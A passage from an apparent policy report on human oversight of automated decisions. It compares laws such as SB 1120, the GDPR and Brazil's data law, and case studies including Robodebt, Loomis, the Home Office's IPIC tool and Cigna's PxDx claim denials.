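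### A decision reserved for clinicians

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter about who decides when health insurers use software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances.

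An insurer therefore cannot give the job to a clerk, and a clinician who looks only at the software's recommendation has not done what the law requires. The law also focuses human effort on the decisions that can harm patients, because an insurer can still let software approve treatment without a clinician. The ICO found the opposite in recruitment. But SB 1120 sets no minimum time for reading the file, so its effect depends on how insurers organise the reviews.

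The table compares the four laws on the questions that a complete rule would settle.

| Question | AI Act, high-risk systems | Platform Work Directive | SB 947 | SB 1120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who? | People with competence, training and authority; two for biometric matches | Staff with competence, training and authority | "A human" | A licensed clinician competent in the issue |
| At what point? | While the system is in use; before any action on a biometric match | Continuing oversight; a human takes decisions to suspend or close accounts | Before the employer uses the output to discipline or dismiss | Before the insurer denies, delays or changes care |
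| With what information? | Whatever is needed to interpret the output | Left to the platform | The system's own data or other relevant information | Provider's recommendation, medical history, individual circumstances |
| With what training? | "Necessary" training | "Necessary" training | Left to the employer | A professional licence |
| With how much time? | Left to the deployer | Left to the platform, but staffing must be sufficient | Left to the employer | Left to the insurer |
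| With what power? | Disregard, override or reverse an output; stop the system | Override automated decisions | Block the use of a faulty output | Make the decision |
| With what protection? | None specified | No dismissal, discipline or other bad treatment for doing the job | None specific to reviewers | None specified |
| With what record? | Automatic system logs | An evaluation at least every two years | A written notice to the employee | No log of individual reviews specified |
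| From when? | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 | 1 July 2027 | January 2025 |

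## When the decision-maker is a public official

The laws described so far apply to particular systems, employers or kinds of data. Public officials must also follow administrative law, the general rules on how public bodies use their powers. British judges developed most of these rules before officials used risk scores. People enforce them through judicial review, in which a court considers whether a decision was lawful but usually not whether it was good.

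Administrative law applies whether or not a decision is solely automated. As Huq points out, the public authority remains legally responsible for a decision even when an official's involvement takes it outside the UK GDPR's safeguards. The first of the four premises is therefore weaker for public bodies, because an official's signature does not exempt a decision from administrative law. People rejected by a private employer or a bank do not have this protection.

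Suppose a council officer has discretion to make hardship payments. Software scores each application from 0 to 100, and the officer has refused every application that scored below 40. Three rules could make those refusals unlawful.

### Fettering and delegation

Officials "fetter" their discretion when they apply a policy so rigidly that nothing about an individual case could change the result. Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, explains in the lecture *AI and Public Law* that a public body may have a general policy as long as it does not refuse to listen. The council can therefore treat 40 as a guide. But if an applicant's kitchen flooded last week, the officer has to consider the flood even if the software has no field for it.

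*Information Law and Automated Governance* (Sales, 2023) describes a 2021 Supreme Court tax case, *HMRC v Tooth*, in which a taxpayer had entered a loss in the blank space on a tax return instead of the expected box. The tax authority argued that the return was inaccurate because a computer would read each box separately. The Court rejected this, holding that a document in English does not change its meaning because a computer reads it. By the same logic, an officer should not ignore what an applicant wrote just because the software could not process it.

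Officials can comply with the rule against fettering without overriding the software often, so a record of no overrides does not prove fettering. Courts also value consistency, and in some circumstances people have a right to a decision under the public body's own policy. An officer who departed from the score only for sympathetic applicants would be open to challenge too.

Under the rule on delegation, a person given a power by Parliament cannot hand it to someone else without legal authority. The *Carltona* doctrine usually allows officials to exercise their minister's powers, but Sales warns public bodies not to assume that it extends to software. A statutory power to delegate to another human may not cover a machine either.

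A council that wants software to decide without an officer must ask whether it has the power to do so. Data protection law used to raise a similar obstacle. Williams's *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* concluded that public authorities would need specific legislation, because people can rarely give free consent to a body with so much power over them. The UK's 2025 reform removed most of that obstacle, but it did not settle whether an older statute that lets "an officer" decide also lets software decide.

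Courts will also have to work out whether a system's output is a "decision" under the statute that confers the power. If it is not, an applicant who received an automated refusal might legally still be waiting for a decision.

Delegation is less of a problem when an official uses the software as an aid, because officials may take advice as long as the adviser does not dictate the result. Sales gives the example of a Home Secretary who acted unlawfully by rubber-stamping other people's advice. On this view, an official can lawfully follow a score if they can show meaningful oversight, which Sales describes much as the 2017 EU guidelines do.

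Administrative law therefore applies to more decisions than Article 22 does, but it is no stricter about what counts as a real review. The council still decides how many applications the officer handles in a day.

### The duty to inquire

The third rule comes from *Tameside*, a case reported in 1977 about a council that wanted to keep its grammar schools. The council had little time to select pupils for the coming year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to introduce comprehensive schools instead.

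Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run an acceptable selection without the teachers.

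The council officer with the risk score may be in a similar position, knowing that an applicant scored 35 but not whether people who score 35 are usually in hardship. Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, a reasonable inquiry must cover whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. An official who relies more on the system needs to find out more about it.

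The main objection is that courts apply the duty to inquire leniently. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over the remains of Richard III, the court said that public bodies decide for themselves how far to inquire, and that a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. A council that had read the vendor's test results might well meet the duty, even if further checks would have been sensible.

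Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because what counts as essential information already depends on the circumstances. A recent detention case gives Huq some support. Kumar-Banerjee (2026) reports in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* that the Home Secretary has a more onerous duty of inquiry in some cases where there is initial evidence of severe mental illness. But that duty concerns facts about the person, and a court would have to extend it to require officials to investigate their software.

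### What would the official have to know?

"How accurate is it?" is too imprecise a question. Williams illustrates this with a system that sorts 23 shapes into suns and lightning bolts. The table replaces the suns with fraudulent claims and the lightning bolts with honest ones. Of the 14 fraudulent and nine honest claims, the system flags seven, four of them correctly.

| Measure | Result | What it tells the official |
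| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 10 of 23 (43%) | How many claims the system classified correctly |
| Sensitivity | 4 of 14 (29%) | How many fraudulent claims it caught |
| Specificity | 6 of 9 (67%) | How many honest claims it left alone |
| Precision | 4 of 7 (57%) | How many flagged claims were fraudulent |
| Negative predictive value | 6 of 16 (38%) | How many unflagged claims were honest |

An official reviewing a flagged claim most needs to know the system's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Here, three of the seven people flagged had done nothing wrong. A manager deciding whether to buy the system would care more about how much fraud it misses.

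Officials cannot always find what they need to know in published figures. DWP reports that its advances model is around three times as effective as random selection. If reviewers would decline 2% of randomly chosen requests, they would decline about 6% of flagged ones, and nearly everyone flagged would be entitled to the money. If they would decline 20% of randomly chosen requests, they would decline about 60% of flagged ones. An official who relied on the flag would need to know which case was closer to the truth. DWP's reviewers do not see the flag, so under Huq's approach they need to know much less about the model than the managers who chose to use it.

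The official should also know what the score leaves out. Sales suggests that courts check whether the human considered the relevance of the system's inputs, how well it performs in live use, factors outside the algorithm, and any uncertainty about whether the inputs cause the predicted outcome. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* adds that an authority that cannot explain where its key inputs came from may struggle to defend its decision.

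A council could test a model and tell its officers what a given score does and does not support, since it would be unrealistic to expect an officer to test it personally. But an officer who had learned every figure in the table could still refuse everyone scoring below 40, so the duty to inquire cannot replace the rule against fettering discretion.

### Risk scores at sentencing

In *Wisconsin v Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin relied on giving the decision-maker this kind of information. A judge had sentenced Loomis with the help of a score that estimated the risk of reoffending from historical data about other people. Loomis challenged its use, partly because only the company that made the software could see how it worked.

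Sales explains that the court did not consider the secrecy unfair, because Loomis could review the score and dispute it before the judge. There was evidence, which the developers disputed, that the tool was more often wrong about black defendants, to their disadvantage. The court chose to inform sentencing judges of this evidence and the tool's limitations, so that they could decide how much weight to give the score. It upheld the sentence because the score had been "not determinative".

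This is a weak test. A judge can honestly say that a score was one factor among several even if it added two years to the sentence. The CJEU's test in SCHUFA, whether someone "draws strongly" on a score, would cover more cases. Judges who are warned that a tool is less accurate for a group still do not know whether it is wrong about the person in court. They could discount every black defendant's score, ignore all the scores or carry on as before, and could defend any of these as giving the score its "appropriate weight".

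Loomis at least knew about the score and could dispute it in open court. Someone who applies to a council for a hardship payment may get neither a hearing nor detailed reasons, since UK public bodies have no general duty to give reasons. An agency that relied on *Loomis* to defend its own scoring tool would therefore copy the warning without the hearing that made it useful.

### How a claimant could prove ignorance

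A claimant in the UK who suspects that an official knew nothing about the software faces several obstacles, most of which Sales describes. The claimant must first find out that software was involved. They normally have three months to bring a claim, and must persuade a judge that it is arguable before it can go ahead. Courts in judicial review do not usually order the authority to disclose documents, and witnesses rarely face cross-examination. If the official never asked about error rates, there may be no record of that.

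The duty of candour greatly helps the claimant, because it requires a public authority to explain all the relevant facts to the court, including those that damage its case. If the council's evidence contains nothing about testing, the claimant can invite the judge to conclude that there was none. Training manuals and design documents may show what officials learned about the system. Courts are also wary of new reasons that an authority gives after a challenge, so a witness statement about how carefully the officer considered the error rate would carry less weight without a record made at the time.

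In a lecture, Sales proposes making this easier. The duty of candour would apply before a claim begins, judges would extend the three-month limit more readily, and the authority would have to explain its system once there were signs of a wider problem. These changes would put the burden on the party that holds the information, much as California's SB 947 does for employers.

Challenging a whole policy is harder than challenging one refusal. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that a policy is not unlawful merely because it creates a risk of unfair decisions. The claimant must show that the policy's own requirements will lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. A written policy that requires an officer to consider every score and allows them to depart from it would probably survive a challenge, because officers could follow it lawfully. Evidence that officers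 routinely accept the scores would help people challenge their own refusals, but each person would have to bring their own case.

A claimant who wins in court may gain little. The court will often send the decision back to the authority, where a better-informed official can lawfully refuse again. If the same fault affected thousands of earlier decisions, judges may also look for a remedy that gives the authority time to fix the system instead of scrapping it.

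### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, shows what can happen when officials do not ask whether a system's output measures the right thing. The scheme averaged income from tax records, used the result to calculate how much a person should have received in benefits, and raised a debt if they had received more.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, their income was A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would apply that average to the fortnights when they were unemployed and raise a debt, even though they had correctly reported earning nothing.

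Anyone who looked at the person's payslips would have seen the mistake. Sales gives Robodebt as an example of a kind of error that human involvement makes less likely, while also making decisions slower and more expensive. But an official who only checked that A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000 would have approved the debt. In *Tameside* terms, the official needed to ask what the person had earned while on benefits and get the information to answer that.

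The scheme led to a test case, a class action and a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry. According to Hall & Wilcox's *Automated decision-making*, the scheme was found unlawful in 2019, and the Royal Commission reached the same conclusion in its July 2023 report. Two of the report's recommendations concerned automation: that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in public services, and that it set up a body, or expand an existing one, to monitor and audit them.

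Neither had become law by September 2026. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government had accepted that it should *consider* a framework. Its consultation drew 20 short survey responses and more than 40 submissions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, a machine-written summary, says it would generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements and require a human override for high-risk systems. The government is unlikely to support her bill and is working on its own, according to Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care*.

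The right to override matters because some newer Australian systems seem to lack it. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), even a reviewer at the Administrative Review Tribunal can only order a new assessment, after which the system decides again. If that is correct, an official who found a Robodebt-style error could send the case back to the system but could not correct the result.

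### The Joint Committee's report

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on AI on 14 September 2026. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026) states that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wants stronger UK GDPR rules on automated decisions and a new AI law with heavier duties for riskier systems.

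Its description of a good reviewer is more demanding. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarises it as saying that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. The "informed" part resembles Huq's reading of *Tameside*. Independence is harder to achieve once the reviewer has seen a score of 35, which supports DWP's practice of hiding the score.

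Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission to act on their own judgement and enough time to do so. The committee's recommendations do not bind the government, which had two months to respond. It made no commitments by that deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, plans a project on automated decisions in the public sector. Until Parliament acts on the committee's recommendations or the Law Commission's project, each council decides what its officers are told about a score and how long they have to question it, subject to occasional judicial review.

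## Human review on request

Someone who thinks an automated decision is wrong usually complains to the organisation that made it before going to court. Several laws give that person a right to have the decision reviewed on request.

When review comes before a decision takes effect, the deployer pays for every review, including the many that change nothing, and the affected person does not need to know about it. In its letter to the Dutch tax authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) listed this kind of review as a legal requirement, saying that meaningful human intervention must come before being selected as a risk has serious consequences for someone. Review on request is cheaper because the deployer pays only for disputed cases. But a taxpayer who had to request it would face the consequences first and then have to work out that software had caused them.

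### Five versions of the right

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can submit | Who looks again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Significant and solely automated, where the organisation relies on a contract or consent | Their point of view | A human acting for the organisation |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Significant and solely automated | Representations | A human acting for the organisation |
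| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit checks that involve automated processing | Their point of view | The lender, through human intervention |
| Québec's private-sector privacy act | Based exclusively on automated processing | Observations | An employee in a position to review the decision |
| Brazil's data protection law, Article 20 | Solely automated and affecting the person's interests | Not specified | Not specified |

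Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. According to Hogan Lovells, the Dutch data protection authority sees an explanation of the decision as what enables people to use these rights. An applicant who does not know why a lender refused has little basis for contesting the refusal. If a statute authorises the automation, as it might for a welfare benefit, Article 22(3) does not apply and the statute must contain its own safeguards.

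The article requires a human reviewer but does not specify who qualifies, so on a literal reading any employee would do. Under the EU authorities' 2017 guidelines, the reviewer needs the same authority as someone whose involvement in a decision counts as meaningful, and should also consider anything added by the person who requested the review.

The UK's Article 22C applies whichever legal ground the organisation relies on. It also requires the organisation to give people information about the decisions it has taken. It describes the reviewer in as little detail as the GDPR does, although the ICO has drafted a new section of guidance on the safeguards.

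The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which has applied since 20 November 2026, drops the word "solely". A lender that uses software to check whether a borrower can repay must offer human intervention even if a loan officer made the final decision, so it cannot avoid this duty by adding a nominal reviewer. The borrower can get an explanation, respond to it, and ask the lender to review both the credit check and the decision. However, the directive does not require a different loan officer for the review, so an officer who nearly always follows the software's score could get the same file back and follow the score again.

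Québec's act has the best description of the reviewer. The employee who receives the person's observations must be in a position to review the decision, so a call-centre worker who can only log the complaint would not qualify. The person can submit observations, but the act does not expressly oblige the employee to reconsider the result. Kenya's data regulator adopted a stronger version of this idea in 2026. A person who contests a decision there must be able to reach a human with authority to reverse it, according to PPC Land.

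### Brazil's missing reviewer

Brazil's 2018 law originally provided for review by a "natural person", meaning a human rather than a company. When Congress amended the law in 2019, it approved a clause that kept human review but required the new data protection authority to take account of an organisation's type and size, or the volume of data it processed. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the clause on 8 July 2019.

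The veto message, Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), argues that opening every solely automated decision to human review would make the business models of many companies unworkable, "notadamente das startups" (start-ups in particular). It adds that review would interfere with how banks assess credit risk, which would reduce lending and affect its price, and in turn affect inflation and monetary policy. The central bank and the economy ministry were among those who recommended the veto.

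The argument about start-ups is weak, because the clause allowed the authority to be more lenient with small companies. The argument about credit is stronger, at least for lenders that make very small loans by phone and might earn less from a loan than a review costs. But its strength depends on how many borrowers would ask for a review and how long each review would take, and the message includes no figures for either. An effect on national inflation seems far-fetched unless a very large share of borrowers asked for reviews.

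A coalition of civil society groups urged Congress to overturn at least three of the nine vetoes in the package, including this one, according to Congresso em Foco's *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso*. Congress overturned five but upheld this one on 2 October 2019. Serpro's *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019), a notice from the federal government's IT company, concludes that another machine may now carry out the review.

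An automated review is sometimes useful. If the applicant first corrects a misplaced comma in their income, running the software again may give the right answer. A second system with better data might catch a mistake by the first. But the same software will normally produce the same result from the same data, and it cannot process an explanation that does not fit any field in the form.

Unlike the EU right, the Brazilian right covers any solely automated decision that affects a person's interests, including one that only defines their consumer or credit profile, and the person doesn't have to show a legal or similarly serious effect. Maranhão and a co-author trace the differences from the EU to how Brazil's legislators worded the right to review. Brazilians can therefore challenge more decisions than Europeans can, but they have no guarantee that a person will read the challenge.

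Legislators are trying again with a bill that would let consumers appeal against automated decisions and ask for a person to review them. A committee of the Chamber of Deputies approved it on 23 June 2026. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) gives credit applications and support for medical diagnoses as examples. The bill protects people as consumers, so it would presumably not help a rejected job applicant.

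The Senate passed Brazil's general AI bill in December 2024, Brasil de Fato (2024) reported, but two researchers, Valente and Martins, criticised the removal of most of its protections for workers, including a measure to secure human review of automated decisions about them. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reports that the Chamber postponed its vote until after the 2026 elections. Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November.

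### What the deployer decides

The employer in the earlier example would need 165 hours for reviews if 5% of its rejected applicants asked for one. It would need 33 hours if 1% asked and 825 hours if 25% asked. Spending five minutes on every rejection would also take 825 hours. The employer designs the process for requesting a review, which can affect how many people ask and therefore how many hours it needs.

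How the employer announces the right probably matters most. A sentence in the refusal email should produce far more requests than a paragraph in the privacy notice. Under the GDPR, organisations must tell people about solely automated decisions when they collect the data, which may be months before the decision, in a privacy notice that few applicants read. Québec requires businesses to disclose the automation by the time they communicate the decision. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to tell refused borrowers that they have a right to a human assessment. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens told the Dutch tax authority that people affected by risk selection must be able to find out about it.

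The channel can undo a good announcement. A link to a short form makes asking easy, whereas a postal address or a demand for certified documents puts people off. A company that closes a worker's account and then accepts requests only through its app has locked out the people who need the process most. (EU platform workers will have a separate right to review under the Platform Work Directive.)

Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has a month to respond to a request and can take two more if the case is complex. That is too slow for a borrower who needs to repair a car this week and will probably try another lender instead. None of the five laws sets a deadline for making a request. An employer may reasonably want one because it needs to fill the job, but a limit of a few days would exclude people who first need help from an adviser.

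A deployer also chooses how independent the reviewer is. Even when the original decision was solely automated, the reviewer may not be independent of the team that bought the software or the manager who has to meet the team's targets. A reviewer who reports to that manager may hesitate to reverse decisions. People who expect this are less likely to ask for a review, so a reviewer from another department could increase both requests and reversals. However, that reviewer may know less about the work and would need enough authority to ensure that a reversal stands.

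A review can correct much more if the reviewer considers new evidence. A reviewer who sees only the original data can catch processing errors but will miss facts the data leave out, such as a protected address or a flooded kitchen. The European, UK and Québec provisions all let the person add something, but none specifies how much weight it should carry. A deployer that invites people to send payslips and letters will get more requests with a real chance of success, but requiring these documents will lead to fewer, because some people do not have them to hand.

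None of the five provisions suspends the decision during the review. When a decision takes away something such as an account or a benefit, suspension can matter more than the review's result, because a month without income does harm that a later reversal cannot undo. Suspension also gives people a reason to request a review even when they expect to lose, which lengthens the queue for everyone else. It would not help someone refused a loan, because the lender will not pay out during the review. An employer could keep a place on the shortlist open, but if it fills the job before the review ends, the review can no longer change the outcome.

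### How many people know, and how many complain

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published a survey in April 2026 in which 37% of respondents did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions, PPC Land reports. Respondents knew their other data rights much better, as 89% knew they could ask what an organisation does with their data and 81% knew they could have it corrected or deleted. The research firm Invior had surveyed 1,480 members of its online citizens' panel a year before publication.

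People may be unaware of the right to human intervention because the GDPR does not include it among the rights that organisations must list in privacy notices, such as the rights to access, correct and delete data. Lack of technical skill is a poor explanation, because even among the most digitally skilled, 40% were unaware of the right.

The true level of awareness is probably lower than the survey suggests. Only 15% of those invited took part, and people who join a citizens' panel are likely to be more engaged than average. Respondents also chose from a list of rights that included a fake one, the right "not to be treated by a computer", which 37% believed was real. Some of those who picked the genuine right must have been guessing too.

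In the same survey, about 19% of respondents had experienced an unexplained adverse decision, such as a blocked account, a refused loan or an impersonal job rejection. Of these, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% went to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and 39% did not complain. Among those who did not complain, 31% did not know they could, 27% did not know where or how, 20% did not think it serious enough and 18% saw no point.

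These figures are only a rough guide to how often people ask for human review, because some complaints may not have been requests for review and some decisions that nobody could explain may not have been automated. The reasons people gave for staying silent also come from only about 110 people. But deployers could address the two most common reasons with better announcements and easier channels.

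People who make a request do not always get a useful answer. Privacy complaints to the Dutch data protection authority rose by 75% in a year, according to DutchNews.nl's *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year* (2026). The authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, was concerned that many organisations respond poorly when people try to use their rights, for example to see or delete their data. The authority intervened in about a third of complaints, usually by explaining the rules or helping to resolve the problem.

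The most helpful figures would be how many people ask for review and how often the reviewer changes the result. None of the five provisions requires deployers to publish either number. A published reversal rate would be as ambiguous as an override rate. If reviewers accept new evidence, they may reverse a result that was correct given the data the software had.

### Whether the right people ask

The case for review on request is that affected people know things the deployer does not. An applicant may know that the income figure on file is wrong, or an employee that their recorded late arrivals were due to dentist's appointments. If people with a good case are more likely to complain, reviewers who handle only complaints will see a higher share of wrong decisions than reviewers who read every file and spend most of their time confirming correct ones.

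Review on request may miss the people a decision harms most, because they may be the least likely to ask. They may be ill, in debt or unsure of the language, or may never learn that there was a decision to contest. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and notes that people often get no notice of automated decisions and no real chance to inspect or challenge them.

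Suppose software refuses 1,000 loan applications, 100 of them wrongly, and 5% of the people correctly refused ask for a review. These figures are invented, and the table is based on the optimistic assumption that the reviewer spots every error.

| Share of wrongly refused people who ask | Requests | Requests that reveal an error | Errors left uncorrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 95 | 53% | 50 |
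| 20% | 65 | 31% | 80 |
| 5% | 50 | 10% | 95 |
| 2% | 47 | 4% | 98 |

Reviewing refusals at random would find an error in 10% of them. Review on request does much better in the first two rows, no better in the third and worse in the fourth, which is the situation the objection describes. Even in the first row, half the errors remain. Both sides can therefore be right, because review on request can find errors very efficiently and still miss most of them.

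The Dutch survey does not show which row is closest to reality, because the published results do not compare people with strong and weak cases. The results do suggest that the answer depends on how visible the decision is. Respondents read short scenarios and judged whether an algorithm was probably behind each one. For targeted advertising, 87% thought so, but only 39% did for repeated job rejections and 36% for a housing applicant who is never invited to a viewing.

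The housing scenario came from a real case in which software miscalculated the income of a man named Jason and excluded him in an automated first selection. He was not told this in a refusal letter and found out only by requesting his data. For decisions like this, a right to review is almost useless unless the deployer tells people that it has made a decision about them.

A lender with clear refusal letters is in a better position, but it still cannot tell from review requests how many mistakes it made about people who did not ask for a review. It could estimate this by having someone review a random sample of undisputed refusals. If those contained errors as often as the disputed ones, people who asked for a review would be no more likely than other refused applicants to have a good case, and the lender would need another way to find its mistakes.

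## Designs that make disagreement costly

The organisation decides how much work a reviewer must do to challenge an output they think is wrong. Agreeing may take one click, while disagreeing may take a written explanation, a supervisor's approval or a message to another department. The organisation also decides what the reviewer sees, how many cases they must finish in a day and whether the screen offers a way to disagree.

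*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work holding that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. A reviewer with the formal power to intervene may lose the motivation if intervening takes too much effort.

### Reasons for rejecting, none for accepting

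UK immigration officials use a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, built it in-house from "business rules". Each rule includes or excludes certain conditions and recommends what staff should consider doing next in a person's case. The tool lists the results in order of priority, and an official accepts or rejects each one.

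The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the training materials after a year of freedom of information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

The time limits could matter as much as the explanation. An official who accepts a recommendation in a hurry and later has doubts may find it too late to change the decision, while one who rejected it has longer to reconsider and accept it.

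It is reasonable to ask officials why they rejected a recommendation, since their answers could show which rules need fixing. But the migrant has more use for the reasons a recommendation was accepted, which officials do not have to give, because acceptance can lead to enforcement action. Lawyers quoted by Privacy International say that officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without giving any reasons, and that the Home Office's records lack detail. Someone who wanted to challenge the resulting decision would have little information to use.

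ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) records the Home Office's side of the dispute over the information request. The Home Office said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and has no targets for how many they accept or reject. Accepting a recommendation does not start any action by itself, because a member of staff must then enter the action in the main casework system. The ICO accepted this account, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents and did not examine how carefully officials review recommendations.

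The extra entry gives officials another chance to reconsider and makes acceptance take more than one click. If the same official makes the entry straight away, it probably adds only typing. The statement about targets also doesn't rule out pressure on officials' time. The Home Office could have no target for acceptances and still expect officials to get through many cases, and Privacy International refers to "punishing targets and casework backlogs". An official with a heavy caseload loses time on every explanation, whether or not anyone counts rejections.

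The two sides also disagree about what the tool recommends. The Home Office said that IPIC only suggests which case to work on next, not whether to grant someone bail. Privacy International found references to bail conditions and deportations in the training materials. Both could be right if the tool recommends that an official *look at* someone's bail conditions. That would leave the official more freedom than a recommended outcome, but the tool would still influence whose conditions are reviewed. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still described IPIC as opaque in October 2026.

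There is a case for asking for reasons. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that high-stakes systems include a field where the human operator justifies the decision in their own words. If the Home Office required this for acceptances as well, accepting would no longer be quicker than rejecting, but reviewing cases would take longer overall.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

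Many US states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The company keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular diagnoses. Software picks out claims that don't match the list and sends them to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denials in batches. Former employees said the medical directors did not see patients' records. One former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took about ten seconds.

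300,000 denials take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Spending five minutes on each would have required about 30 doctors working full time.

To disagree, a doctor would have had to take a claim out of the batch, find the patient's file and read it. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender, so a doctor would have had little reason to single one out. The time spent would also have shown up in a monthly spreadsheet that showed medical directors how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. ProPublica does not report that Cigna punished slow doctors, but one who opened every file would have compared badly with a colleague who cleared 121,000 claims.

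An internal Cigna presentation from 2014 suggests why the review had to be so short. Cigna was considering whether to add a nerve test to the list, which it later did. At the time, it paid every claim for the test without review. It estimated that adding the test would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which involves a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Even at $200 each, ordinary reviews of those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than Cigna expected to save. The denials would save money only if each review cost less than about $135.

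Patients could appeal, but in another document Cigna estimated that only 5% would. If that was true of the 300,000 denials, about 285,000 were never appealed. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to cover his own $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

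Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them. It said PxDx was meant to pay for routine screenings faster by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes. It also said that the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody is denied care. That point is fair, although the patient may still have to pay the bill.

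Automatic approval is a sensible use of such a list, but it does not explain the denials. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims. He defended the process, saying that it rejects only claims Cigna has a right to deny and that reviewing each one by hand would make medicine more expensive. He also described building a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, another insurer. UnitedHealthcare replied that its technology allows fast decisions that comply with the law, but did not directly say whether it uses such a system.

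### The Cigna litigation

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the patients accuse Cigna of falsely promising that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that the lawsuits are based on a misunderstanding of how the PxDx process works and when the company uses it.

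In spring 2025 the judge let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The judge dismissed the claims for the denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

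In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary, but denied that it is an "algorithm". The label makes little difference to the patient, because a doctor who signs without reading can reject a claim just as finally using a simple list as using a sophisticated model.

By August 2026 the case had two named plaintiffs, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October for permission to represent everyone affected, with written arguments continuing until March 2027. The court had set the trial for November 2027 and has not yet ruled on what Cigna's doctors did. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

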